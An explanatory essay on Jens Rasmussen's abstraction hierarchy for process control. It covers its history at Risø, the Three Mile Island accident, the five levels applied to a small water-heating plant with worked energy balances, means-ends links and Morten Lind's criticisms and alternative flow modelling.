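# Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy as a model of deep system understanding

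## Why automated plants still need people who understand them

The abstraction hierarchy is a way of describing a complex engineered system, such as a power station or a chemical plant, so that people can reason about it when it goes wrong. It describes the system at several levels, from the purpose of the whole down to the shape and position of the parts, with each level serving as the means to the one above. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed it in the 1970s at Risø, a national laboratory near Roskilde, and designers have since used it to decide what information a control room should give its operators. Automatic equipment runs a modern plant almost all the time, but the plant still keeps a staff, partly to deal with failures that the designers didn't foresee and the manuals don't cover. Rasmussen wanted to specify what those people need to know.

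### From equipment to operators

Denmark set up Risø for research into peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Rasmussen joined in 1956 and headed the Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to a tribute by the US National Academy of Engineering (NAE). The department supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments. Its first reliability studies were also about equipment, and examined how often electronic instruments failed and how far duplicate instrument channels made a reactor safer.

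Engineers of the 1960s generally treated reliability as a matter of components. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, traces how Rasmussen came to include the operator, and gives two reasons why better equipment was not enough. A designer cannot work through every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment for a very rare fault may cost more than anyone will pay. An operator can improvise, but the same flexibility makes people hard to predict, and a 1976 Risø report called the human element "the imp of the system".

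Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, took his evidence from 29 serious accidents that the journal *Nuclear Safety* had reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen had happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, which are shielded enclosures for handling radioactive sources. Human actions had started roughly three quarters of the accidents, but simple slips mattered in only three. Most of the accidents began during non-routine work, such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance, and in nearly all of them, Rasmussen judged, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

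Reactors tend to shut down automatically when someone mishandles them, which might have hidden the effect of some kinds of error. Rasmussen therefore also read reports of about a hundred air transport accidents, where no automatic shutdown was possible. Slips again played a small part. Crews mostly failed when they had to adjust their procedures while weighing many quantities at once, typically when landing in bad weather using both the view through the window and the instruments.

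This evidence is soft, and Rasmussen presented it that way. He had only a few complicated cases, which he sorted by his own judgement. Accident reports also leave out the slips that safeguards caught. In about a third of the nuclear cases, somebody had foreseen the danger and prescribed a procedure against it, but the operators had not followed it. Such procedures are a nuisance on an ordinary day, and Rasmussen thought operators were very likely to "improve" them at the expense of the safety margin. When he and the engineer Kim Vicente returned to the review in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), they wrote that the errors arose in situations which designers had not anticipated, or could not have. The 1969 paper does not fully support that summary. It does support the narrower finding that operators had much more trouble identifying the condition of the plant than deciding what to do once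 they had identified it.

### Events that no list contains

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are, first to the operators and then to the designers:

- Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skill to deal with them from training and long experience.
- Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but designers have thought about them and provided a procedure, an automatic controller or some other aid.
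- Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are new to the operators, and the designers did not foresee them either. Operators have no ready-made solution and must improvise one.

Engineers can move events from the unanticipated class to the anticipated one by planning for them, but they cannot plan for every event. Designers of nuclear plants work from a set of scenarios that they judge likely and severe enough to consider. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, an official task force pointed out that such a set is a sample of representative cases and is not meant to be complete. A plant with a thousand possible single faults has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, even without counting the order in which the faults occur or what the operators do between them.

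Control room displays have the same gap when designers choose a set of events, work out what an operator would need to diagnose each one, and put that information on the panel. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method by definition cannot cover an event outside the set, and their logic seems sound. They also claim that unanticipated events are the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. That claim is empirical, and the 1969 review only partly supports it, because many of the accidents in the review involved a danger that somebody had foreseen.

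### Skills, rules and knowledge

The work people do in these situations differs in kind as well as in difficulty. By 1983 Rasmussen had settled on three categories of behaviour, distinguished by how a person represents the regularities in their surroundings.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement without conscious control, such as riding a bicycle or playing an instrument. Most of it happens too fast to correct step by step and depends on an internal model of how the body and its surroundings move. People usually cannot explain how they do it.

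In rule-based behaviour, a person combines such routines by following a stored rule that links a situation to an action. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and the person can usually report it. They often don't have the goal explicitly in mind. Someone can follow a recipe without asking why the oven must be hot, as long as the situation resembles those in which the recipe worked before.

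People use knowledge-based behaviour when no practised skill or stored rule fits the situation. They have to state the goal, form a plan and test it against the goal, either by trying it on the real system or by working out its consequences mentally. Working out the consequences requires a mental model, an internal representation of how the system is put together and how its parts affect one another. When trying a plan on a nuclear plant would be dangerous, operators rely heavily on their mental model.

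Reasoning of this sort is slow and laborious, and its errors can be large. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers had a standard deviation more than ten times as large because some were far off.

People tend to avoid reasoning from first principles when they can. In work Rasmussen described in 1969, electronics technicians thought aloud while tracing faults in instruments and television sets, in about thirty cases. They followed standard sequences of simple checks and seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit, even when the experimenters had arranged the fault so that a little thought would provide a short cut. Their methods were hard to give up because they were mostly very efficient. The psychologist Gary Klein found something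 similar among experts in fire fighting, military operations and engineering design, who often handled non-routine incidents by recognising a workable action and taking it. His findings suggest that people do not always respond to unfamiliar events with knowledge-based behaviour. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that a process plant differs from the settings Klein studied because operators cannot see the process and must rely on instruments.

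### One flowmeter, read in three ways

Rasmussen matched each of the three kinds of behaviour to a way of reading an instrument, as a signal, a sign or a symbol. He illustrated all three with a single flowmeter on a pipe with a valve.

An operator holding the flow at a set value watches the needle and corrects when it drifts from the mark, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane. In this skill-based behaviour, the reading is a *signal*, a continuous quantity that guides movement and has no further meaning.

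The operator may instead read the needle as a *sign*, which calls up a stored rule. With the valve open, a reading at the set value needs no action, and any other reading means "adjust the flow". With the valve closed, the meter should show no flow, and if it shows some, the rule is to recalibrate the meter. Such rules can be sensible, but they do not let the operator predict what the system will do in situations they were not made for.

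Now suppose the operator recalibrates the meter, but with the valve still closed, the needle returns to the same wrong position. The rule no longer helps, so the operator has to take the reading as a *symbol*, a statement about flow in a pipe, and ask what could make it true, such as a leak. This requires knowing that the meter measures flow, that a closed valve should stop the flow, and how the pipe connects the two. The needle is in the same position at the second and third readings, and what the operator does with it depends on intentions and expectations. Rasmussen thought the switch from sign to symbol was difficult to make.

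Rasmussen's 1969 paper includes an example, taken from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, of somebody who misread an anomaly. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande, mapping the sky, found that one star had shifted against its neighbours between two nights, which stars do not do. He crossed out the first observation and put a question mark beside the second. The object was the planet Neptune, which went undiscovered for another half century. Rasmussen remarked that Lalande was recording positions by a fixed routine and was not thinking about a physical system. In Rasmussen's later vocabulary, Lalande took the discrepancy as a "sign" of an observer's error.

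### Three Mile Island

The reactor operators at Three Mile Island faced the same difficulty on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reconstructs the first hours of the accident. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as the designers had intended. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the valve's electric power had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. More than a hundred alarms went off within the first minutes, and cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes.

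The operators judged the amount of water in the circuit by the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water with steam above it that regulates the circuit's pressure. This works in normal operation. That morning the level rose, and the operators had learned in training never to let the circuit fill completely. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one of the two emergency pumps that had started automatically and throttled the other, cutting the flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. About a minute later the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level rose further while the circuit as a whole was losing water.

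Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, in which operators apply their usual rule when its conditions no longer hold. They also write that the pressurizer was mainly full of steam, but according to the President's Commission, the steam was in the reactor and the displaced water was in the pressurizer. Either way, the pressurizer level no longer measured what the operators thought it did. They should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that the circuit was leaking. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found a high level with a low pressure, a combination he had never seen.

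Frederick and his colleague Craig Faust later testified to Congress, and Rasmussen quoted them in 1983 to show what it is like to depend on signs when they no longer work. Frederick said the instruments were there "to provide indications for whatever anticipated casualties you might have" (by "casualties" he meant accidents). In other situations, they could lead an operator to wrong inferences. He had interpreted the level gauge according to the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents the designers had considered. Faust said the crew had several procedures in front of them, but the one they needed had not been written, and "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

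Yet designers had foreseen an open relief valve. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's opening. Three Mile Island is therefore only partly an example of an unanticipated event. The crew faced the open valve in a combination of events that they had never met in the plant or in training, and with a misleading gauge. The procedures for an open valve could help them only if they suspected that the valve was open.

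The operators would have had to ask what the pressurizer level depends on, and when it stops following the amount of water in the circuit, to suspect this. A rule about keeping the level within bounds doesn't include that information. A full set of plant drawings might not have helped either, because a reactor has many thousands of parts and people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once. What must a person know about a system to reason about situations the rules don't cover?

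## The five levels, from purpose to physical form

Vicente and Rasmussen answer this question by analyzing the system before the person, starting from control theory. Under the law of requisite variety, complex systems require complex controllers, so a designer cannot remove a plant's complexity and can only decide whether the designer, the machine or the operator will handle it. In linear systems theory, a good controller must be, or contain, a model of the system it controls. Extending that result to people is an analogy, but if operators do need a model of the plant, a designer can at least work out what a correct one would contain.

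The abstraction hierarchy sorts a system's constraints, the relations between variables that hold while the system works as intended, into levels. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, these constraints can come from the system's purposes, the laws of nature, organisational and legal policies, the functions that designers built in, the characteristics of the equipment, and the position and appearance of the parts. Building such a hierarchy for a particular system is called work domain analysis.

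Rasmussen first published the hierarchy in a 1979 technical report and presented it again in 1983 alongside his account of skills, rules and knowledge. Between the two publications, he renamed the middle level from "functional structure" to "generalised functions". The newer name fits better because the level covers functions that recur in many plants, whatever equipment performs them.

### What each level describes

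Functional purpose, the top level, covers what the system is for and the limits its surroundings set. For a nuclear power station, that means the electricity it must supply and the radioactivity it must not release. Someone working at this level wants to know whether the plant is achieving what its owners and neighbours expect. The description leaves out how the plant does this, so a coal-fired station could share much of it.

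Abstract function covers the overall flows and balances of mass, energy, information or value that the system must maintain to meet its purpose. In the power station, heat has to leave the reactor as fast as the fuel gives it off, or the reactor gets hotter. At this level, it is useful to ask where a quantity enters, where it collects and where it goes. The crew at Three Mile Island needed to know this about the water in the cooling circuit. Abstract function leaves out the processes behind the flows, so boiling, conduction and electrical heating all appear as transfers of energy.

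The generalised function level adds those processes as standard functions, such as cooling, heat transfer or feedback control. An engineer can recognise cooling in a reactor, a car and a refrigerator, and can ask in each case whether it is working and how well. The description still leaves out the equipment, so it is the same whether a pump or natural convection moves the coolant.

The level of physical function describes particular pieces of equipment, what each can do and how they connect. The vocabulary becomes specialised here because it has to cover the electrical, mechanical and chemical processes inside each component. Questions at this level include how much water a given pump delivers and which tank lies downstream of a given valve. Piping and wiring diagrams also belong here, though they seldom show why the plant has the pump.

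Physical form, the lowest level, covers the appearance, shape, material and location of a system's parts. It includes facts that a piping diagram omits, such as whether two pumps stand in the same room, where one burst pipe could flood both. A technician also needs this information to find the right valve among ten similar ones. But a description of physical form alone leaves out what the parts do.

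### A small plant at all five levels

Ann Bisantz and Kim Vicente noted in *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) that researchers cited the hierarchy widely but had published surprisingly few examples of its application. They supplied one, a computer program containing a model of a small heating process at several levels. A user entered qualitative information about the state of the process, and a fairly simple reasoning mechanism worked through the model to produce a line of reasoning about the event, including for some difficult faults. They kept the mechanism separate from the model, so everything specific to the plant was in the hierarchy. The program is good evidence that an engineer can write the levels down precisely enough to reason from, but it doesn't show whether operators reason the same way.

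The process is DURESS, short for DUal REservoir System Simulation. Pumps and valves supply water to two reservoirs, and heaters warm it before it flows out to users. The experiment in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* used DURESS, as did later ones. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a successor, DURESS II, runs in real time and was designed to be representative of industrial systems. The table describes a simplified plant of this type, with illustrative entries rather than those of Bisantz and Vicente's program.

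| Level | The plant at this level | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver water from each reservoir at the rate and temperature that users demand, without overflowing a tank or heating an empty one | Is the water leaving at the right rate and temperature? |
| Abstract function | Mass and energy enter each reservoir, collect there and leave | Is this reservoir gaining or losing water, and is it gaining or losing energy? |
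| Generalised function | Supplying, storing, heating and discharging water | Is the heating keeping up with the supply? |
| Physical function | Pumps, valves, tanks and heaters, with their capacities, settings and connections | How far open is this valve, and which tank does it feed? |
| Physical form | The size, shape, material and position of each item | Where is the valve, and what does it look like? |

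A reservoir appears in every row. As physical form, it is a steel tank of a certain size in a certain place. (DURESS is a simulation, so this row describes the plant it represents.) As a component, the reservoir has a maximum capacity and connects to inlet valves, a heater and an outlet valve. Together with that equipment, it performs the standard functions of storing and heating water. At the level of abstract function, it is a store of mass and a store of energy, and the valves and heater are flows into and out of those stores. The functional purpose specifies the correct flow and temperature.

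Two equations express the balances for one tank:

dM/dt = F_in − F_out

M c dT/dt = F_in c (T_in − T) + Q

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the mass of water in the tank, in kilograms, and t is time, in seconds.
- F_in and F_out are the flows of water into and out of the tank, in kilograms per second.
- T is the temperature of the water in the tank and T_in that of the water coming in, both in degrees Celsius.
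- c is the specific heat capacity of water, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, which is about 4.18 kilojoules.
- Q is the heat that the heater puts into the water, in kilowatts.

The equation for mass subtracts outflow from inflow. The equation for temperature assumes that the tank is well mixed, so that all the water, including the water leaving, is at temperature T, and that no heat escapes through the walls. Measured relative to zero degrees, the energy of the water in the tank is M c T. Incoming water adds F_in c T_in every second, outgoing water removes F_out c T, and the heater adds Q. Because both M and T can change, the energy changes at the rate M c dT/dt + c T dM/dt. Setting this rate equal to the net energy added per second, replacing dM/dt with F_in − F_out, and cancelling gives the temperature equation above.

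F_out has dropped out of it because water that leaves the tank carries its own share of the energy away, without changing the temperature of the water that remains. If a tank holds 500 kilograms of water at 40°C, 2 kilograms flow in and out every second, and the incoming water is at 10°C, the heater must supply 2 × 4.18 × 30, or about 251 kilowatts. Users now ask for 3 kilograms a second, and the operator opens the outlet valve to provide it. The temperature stays at exactly 40°C, so an operator who watched only the thermometer would see nothing wrong, but the tank loses a kilogram every second and is empty after a little over eight minutes.

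If the operator opens the inlet valve by the same amount at the same moment, the water level holds, but the temperature starts to fall by about 3.6 degrees a minute and eventually settles at 30°C. Keeping the water at 40°C would take about 376 kilowatts. The heater can give only 300, so the plant cannot sustain more than about 2.4 kilograms a second at that temperature, whatever the operator does with the valves. The 300-kilowatt limit belongs to the level of physical function, and the demand for 3 kilograms a second belongs to functional purpose. Only the energy balance shows that they conflict. The blog post *what does an ecological interface look like* (2018) notes that Vicente's display for DURESS was organised around these mass and energy balances.

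### What a higher level adds

Rasmussen wrote in 1983 that moving up a level removes details of material and equipment but, "more fundamentally", adds information about the principles by which the elements at the lower level work together. An inventory of the tank's parts could give the capacity of each valve and the power of the heater and still omit the fact that 50% more flow needs 50% more heat, which depends on the parts together.

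In principle, it seems possible to derive the mass and energy balances from a full description of the parts and the laws of physics. Stating them separately still helps in practice, because an operator with four alarms sounding is better off having the balance than having to derive it. Purpose, however, cannot be derived this way. That users want water at 40°C and not at 30°C cannot be worked out from the physics of the tank. The same tank and heater could supply hot water or get rid of surplus electrical power, and a temperature that is a fault in one plant would be normal in the other. Rasmussen described the relation between levels as many-to-many, because many physical arrangements can serve one purpose and one arrangement can serve many purposes.

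Rasmussen concluded that what people can carry over from one system to another depends on the level of their knowledge. Knowledge at the low levels carries over to systems built from the same parts, so someone who knows how a type of pump wears out can use that in any plant with such a pump. Knowledge at the high levels carries over to systems with the same purpose. An operator who has kept a tank of water at a fixed temperature with an electric heater, for example, knows a good deal about doing it with a gas burner. Analogies work because two physically different systems can have the same description at a higher level. The mass equation for the tank is also the equation for the money in a bank account, with deposits and withdrawals in place of inflow and outflow.

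Going up a level also differs from grouping parts into larger parts, which Rasmussen called aggregation and treated as a separate way of making a problem manageable. A pump, a valve and the pipe between them make up a feed line, which is still a piece of equipment, described by its capacity and connections. Describing the same items as a supply of water is abstraction, because the description would also fit a tank on a hill. Part-whole decomposition, the reverse of aggregation, divides a system into subsystems and components and is possible at any level. For example, an engineer can split the energy balance of the whole plant into a balance for each reservoir without mentioning any heaters.

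Designers use both ends of the hierarchy. Rasmussen quoted the architect Christopher Alexander, who thought one could describe any form by what it is or by what it does, and that solving a design problem meant finding a single description that covered both. In Rasmussen's account, designers go back and forth between the levels rather than working down in order from purpose to physical form, and an invention happens when a line of thought leading up from the hardware suddenly meets one leading down from the purpose.

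### Properties of a stratified hierarchy

The idea of describing one system in several vocabularies was not peculiar to Risø. Vicente and Rasmussen place the abstraction hierarchy in a class that the systems theorists Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara called stratified hierarchies, and they list five properties of the class:

1. All the levels deal with the same system, and differ only in how they describe it. The steel tank and the store of energy are one object.
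2. Each level has its own terms, concepts and principles. Corrosion is a concept for describing steel, and conservation is one for describing flows.
3. The choice of levels depends on the observer, and on what the observer knows and wants to control, although for many systems some levels seem natural.
4. The requirements for proper working at one level are constraints on the levels below, while the lower levels determine how the state of the system actually develops. A steady water level requires equal flows in and out, which limits the valve settings that make sense. Whether the water really stays level depends on the valves.
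5. People understand the system better by crossing levels. Going up, they see what something matters for, and going down, they get a more detailed explanation of how the system achieves it.

These properties exclude many familiar hierarchies. A chain of command doesn't qualify because every level must describe the same thing, and a general and a private are different people. Vicente and Rasmussen also distinguish the abstraction hierarchy from hierarchies ordered by size, timescale, authority or the flow of information, because its adjacent levels are related as ends and means.

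The number of levels is not fixed at five, because the observer partly chooses them. Vicente and Rasmussen state that the number and content of the levels vary between domains, depending on the kinds of constraint in each. Five levels have proved useful for process control. Rasmussen's hierarchy is therefore a framework for describing systems, and a system that needs four or six levels does not refute it. A critic has to take a particular hierarchy and look for an important constraint that fits none of its levels. Even in the process-control version, placing some constraints takes some thought. Legal policies, for instance, have no level of their own and fit most naturally among the limits that belong to functional purpose.

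### Other names for other kinds of work

In 1983, Rasmussen drew up a parallel set of levels for describing human beings. Anatomy was at the bottom, followed by physiology, psychological mechanisms and information processing, with values and intentions at the top. Analysts have since built hierarchies for hospitals, vehicles and other settings where "abstract function" is hard to interpret, and many of them use different names for the levels. Functional purpose keeps its name, but abstract function becomes values and priority measures, generalised function becomes purpose-related functions, physical function becomes object-related processes, and physical form becomes physical objects.

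In *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit*, Krupp, Steege and colleagues (2022) used these level names, shortening one to "values and priorities", to study how nurses decide when to get very ill patients out of bed. They drew on hospital policies, published guidelines, 32 hours of observation and interviews with 20 nurses in two hospitals. They then showed the draft hierarchy to some of the nurses and asked what was missing, unclear or redundant. The table gives some entries from their hierarchy.

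| Rasmussen's name | Later name | In the intensive care unit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purpose | Stabilising patients and giving high-quality care |
| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Patient outcomes, nurse safety, nurse competence, throughput of patients |
| Generalised function | Purpose-related functions | Vigilance over a patient's stability, awareness of what is happening on the unit |
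| Physical function | Object-related processes | Coordination, availability of suitable staff |
| Physical form | Physical objects | Staff, walkers and other equipment, computers |

The new names change the meaning as well as the wording. Krupp and colleagues define values and priorities as criteria for judging how well the unit is performing its purpose, which makes them different from balances. In the tank, anyone who knows the flows can calculate how much heat an extra kilogram a second will take. No equation shows how much admitting people faster will set back patients' recovery, so the nurses have to weigh one against the other. One nurse told the interviewers about putting a patient back to bed earlier than she or he had wanted to, because two very sick people were being admitted. The hierarchy shows that both considerations matter, which helps someone designing a display for the unit,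 but it cannot show whether the decision was right.

The bottom two levels have also changed. Rasmussen's physical function level contains the components and their capacities and connections, and his physical form level contains their appearance and location. Under the later names, the components are at the bottom as physical objects, and the level above lists what they do. This arrangement makes it easy to leave out location, which mattered to the nurses. One complained about walkers because staff had to order them up and wait for them to arrive.

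The older names still fit outside the process industries where physics governs the work. One example is the TERP, an aircraft display by Amelink and colleagues, which is also mentioned in the 2018 blog post that discusses the DURESS display. The TERP was inspired by autopilots that work with potential and kinetic energy. When a pilot dives, the aircraft exchanges height for speed, and its total energy changes only as the engines add energy and drag removes it. "Values and priority measures" would be an odd name for this, because it is a balance in the same sense as the one for the tank.

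Analysts must also decide where the system ends. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) treats a cyclist and a bicycle as a single system whose purpose is a safe and effective ride to a destination. Its physical objects include the rider's muscles and nervous system as well as technical parts, and its purpose-related functions include propulsion and route planning. The DURESS hierarchy excludes the operator, who is the person who needs the description. The intensive care hierarchy, like the cycling one, includes people. It counts the nurses among the unit's resources and their vigilance among its functions. This makes sense because the unit consists largely of people at work, but the list mixes what a nurse has to understand about the unit with what a nurse does there.

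## How the levels are linked, and the dispute over what the links mean

A means-ends link joins an item at one level to an item at the level directly above or below. Analysts check a proposed link by asking why the item is there and how the system achieves it. The answer to "why" should lie one level up and the answer to "how" one level down, according to *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a guide written at an Australian defence laboratory.

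Heating is one of the water plant's generalised functions. The plant heats water to maintain the energy balance of each tank, one level up, using a 300-kilowatt electric heater, one level down.

The test also works for the heater, where the "why" is heating and the "how" is elements of a certain size and material, mounted low enough to stay under water. For the energy balance, the "why" is that users want warm water, and the "how" is heating, supplying and discharging. Every item between the top and the bottom is therefore an end for the items below it and a means for those above.

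In the hierarchy, the answer to "how" is always a structural means, not an action. In an example that Naikar and colleagues take from Vicente, a furnace and a fireplace are structural means of keeping a house warm, while going down to the basement and lighting the fire are actions. The hierarchy leaves out actions because they suit particular situations, and the description has to hold in situations that nobody has thought of.

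### Several means and several ends

The links are rarely one-to-one. In the water plant, the pump that fills a tank serves two functions, because the water arrives at 10°C and so also cools the tank. An operator can cool the tank in two ways, by pumping in more water or turning down the heater.

Suppose the heater jams at its full 300 kilowatts while users are drawing 2 kilograms of water a second. If the operator did nothing, the water would warm to about 46°C. The operator can hold it at 40°C by raising the flow through the tank to about 2.4 kilograms a second, but users then get more water than they asked for. Someone who follows the links up from the pump to both of its functions can see this side effect before adjusting a valve.

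Naikar and colleagues find the same pattern in a home, where a stove, an oven or a microwave can cook a meal, and one telephone line can carry either a phone call or an internet connection. They argue that if every end had only one means, the work would be predetermined and nobody would need to make decisions.

A good choice of middle level can untangle such links. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, analyses an aircraft coming in to land. The pilot has to follow a planned speed and a planned height, using the throttle and the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. Some pilots use the throttle for height and the elevator for speed, and others do the reverse. Amelink argues that neither control governs speed or height independently, and turns to the aircraft's total energy, the quantity behind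 the TERP display:

E = ½mV² + mgh

Here m is the aircraft's mass, V its speed, h its height above the runway and g the acceleration due to gravity. The throttle changes E, while the elevator moves energy between the two terms and hardly changes their sum. Slowing from 70 to 65 metres a second, for example, frees enough energy to raise the aircraft about 34 metres. An aircraft that is too low and too fast may have the right total energy, in which case the pilot only has to raise the nose. Each control affects both speed and height, but at the level of energy each has one main effect.

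### Levels and parts in one table

Part-whole decomposition is in principle independent of abstraction. Rasmussen and Lind note in *Coping with complexity* (1981) that the two tend to go together in practice, so people think about production for the plant as a whole and about physical details one component at a time.

Analysts combine means-ends and part-whole links in a table called the abstraction-decomposition space, where the former run between rows and the latter between columns. The table below shows this space for the water plant, with illustrative entries.

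| Level | Whole plant | One reservoir with its equipment | Single components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Warm water for all users | The right flow and temperature from this reservoir | |
| Abstract function | Mass and energy entering and leaving the plant | Mass and energy balances of this reservoir | |
| Generalised function | Supplying, storing, heating and discharging water | The same functions for this reservoir | |
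| Physical function | Total pumping and heating capacity | Which valves feed the tank and which drain it | A heater that gives up to 300 kilowatts |
| Physical form | Layout of the plant | Position of the tank and its pipes | Size and material of the heater |

Vicente defined each cell of the abstraction-decomposition table as a complete description of the same system, which implies that an analyst could fill every cell. Naikar and colleagues filled all fifteen cells for a home, and gave the dishwasher purposes of its own, such as cleaning and saving time. In many other published tables, according to Amelink, the detail lies along the diagonal from top left to bottom right and the other two corners stay empty, so the part-whole dimension adds very little.

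Amelink blames the popular examples for this, because Rasmussen originally meant analysts to divide each level separately. The water plant supports that reading. A tank's energy balance divides into stored energy, incoming energy, outgoing energy and heat from the heater, while the equipment divides into valves, a tank and a heater. These parts don't match one to one, since the inlet valve affects both the mass and the energy in the tank. Shared columns therefore work only in special cases, and Amelink cites Rasmussen's example of computer repair as one.

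### Reasons run down and causes run up

Means-ends links can also be followed in one direction to explain why a system works and in the other to explain why it fails. Rasmussen took this idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi held that physics and chemistry can explain why a machine breaks down, but that explaining why it works requires the principles its makers followed, which depend on its purpose. In Rasmussen and Lind's version, the requirements for proper function come down the hierarchy from the purpose, while the causes of malfunction come up from the equipment.

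Suppose the heater has three elements of 100 kilowatts each, and users want 2 kilograms of water a second at 40°C. The energy balance then requires about 251 kilowatts, so all three elements have to work. Each of these requirements is the reason for the one below it in the hierarchy. If the wire in one element melts, the heater can supply only 200 kilowatts, the tank loses energy faster than it gains it, and the water cools to about 34°C. The melted wire causes effects at successively higher levels.

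According to Rasmussen and Lind, the operator's task comes from the difference between what the plant should be doing and what it is doing. In this case the difference is six degrees at the level of purpose, 51 kilowatts in the energy balance at the intended temperature, and one element at the level of equipment.

Calling the melted wire a fault requires knowing what it was for, because it obeys the laws of physics as well as an intact one does. A heating element with a melted wire is broken whatever temperature the users want, since its purpose is to turn current into heat. Much the same physical event in a fuse is correct operation, because the wire is supposed to melt when the current is too high. Whether the plant is doing its job depends on what the users want. If they wanted water at 30°C, the balance would require only 167 kilowatts, and two elements would be enough.

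Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, point out that operators need to know how the plant's state deviates from a normal, specified or forbidden state, rather than have an absolute description of it. This gives some structure even to unforeseen events, because a designer can list the states the plant should be in even if they can't list every fault. But the method depends on that list being complete. A seized standby pump, for example, changes no flow or temperature, so it escapes notice unless somebody has specified that the pump must be ready to run.

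The downward direction also has exceptions, because some requirements for proper operation come from the hardware rather than from the system's purpose. Rasmussen and Lind note that choosing a piece of equipment introduces side effects and unwanted degrees of freedom, which the designer then has to remove, for instance with a control loop. An electric heater can run in an empty tank and destroy itself. The users' demand for warm water doesn't rule this out, so the constraint against heating an empty tank comes from the choice of heater.

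### Lind's objections

Morten Lind, who co-authored both reports, later became a critic of the hierarchy. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he concluded that the levels and the relations between them are vaguely defined. He wanted modellers to give up the fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify levels in a particular system. Amelink goes through his objections one by one.

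Lind found that mass and energy, at the level of abstract function, are not enough to define a power plant's overall purpose. They leave out money, for example. An energy balance gives the megawatts leaving the station, but a station that sells electricity also has to earn more than it spends on fuel. Rasmussen's definition allows flows of money at this level. But if the level can include anything that flows or balances, the definition gives an analyst little help in deciding what to include.

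Lind also thought that the word "function" covers two things. A coin functions as money because people agree that it does, whereas a pump can move water because of how it is built. A power plant's emergency pump has both kinds of function, because the plant's rules also reserve it for emergencies. A mechanic can restore its ability to pump, but changing its role requires changing the rules. The hierarchy has no way to record the two kinds separately.

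Another objection is that a strict hierarchy cannot represent loops, because it places every means below its end. A power station needs its pumps to generate electricity, and the pumps run on electricity, so pumping and generating electricity are each a means to the other. Amelink advises analysts to avoid circular structures because the hierarchy doesn't support them, but a model that omits this loop leaves out the reason many power stations cannot restart without electricity from elsewhere.

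Control systems are also hard to fit into the hierarchy. A thermostat makes the heater respond to the temperature but doesn't heat the water itself. Rasmussen listed control loops alongside heat transfer as generalised functions, although a control loop acts on heat transfer. Lind wanted at least two closely coupled hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control. He regarded the problem as a gap in the method, not a flaw in the concept.

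His remaining complaints are about how people build these models. The hierarchy includes no guidance on where to find the necessary knowledge, which level each piece belongs to, or how to check the result. Analysts learn mostly from published examples and may copy their hidden assumptions.

The complaint about loops seems the most serious, since new names or better definitions for the levels would not fix it. A designer who wants a reminder to display energy as well as valve positions can tolerate vague definitions, but a computer program needs precise ones. Bisantz and Vicente made the levels precise enough for a program to reason about DURESS, but they did it for one plant, and Lind argued that the general definitions leave the next analyst to do that work again. He accepted that any attempt to clarify the hierarchy will reduce the range of systems it can describe.

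### Multilevel Flow Modeling

Lind had been developing an alternative since his work with Rasmussen. Multilevel Flow Modeling describes a plant with a small vocabulary of functions that act on material or energy. A source provides it, a transport moves it, a storage holds it, a balance splits or converts it, and a sink receives it. Lind (2011), in *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling*, illustrates the method with a mill in which falling water turns a wheel and the wheel turns a grindstone. The path of the water forms one flow structure:

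river (source) → sluice gate (transport) → channel (storage) → fall onto the wheel (transport) → buckets (storage) → fall from the wheel (transport) → river downstream (sink)

The functions come with rules of cause and effect. If the gate lets in too much water, the channel fills above its normal level. If the channel is too full, more water may fall onto the wheel. This last effect depends on the equipment, because a pump drawing from the channel at a fixed rate would take the same amount whatever the level. The modeller therefore has to state whether a storage influences the transport next to it or merely takes part. The rules are the same for every plant, so a program can apply them to a new plant as soon as an engineer has built the model.

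The mill's other two flow structures track energy and grain. Energy flows from the moving water through the wheel and gears to the stone, where grinding uses some of it and friction turns some into heat. Grain flows from the funnel through the stones, where it becomes flour and shells. Delivering water is the means of providing energy, and energy is the means of moving and grinding the grain.

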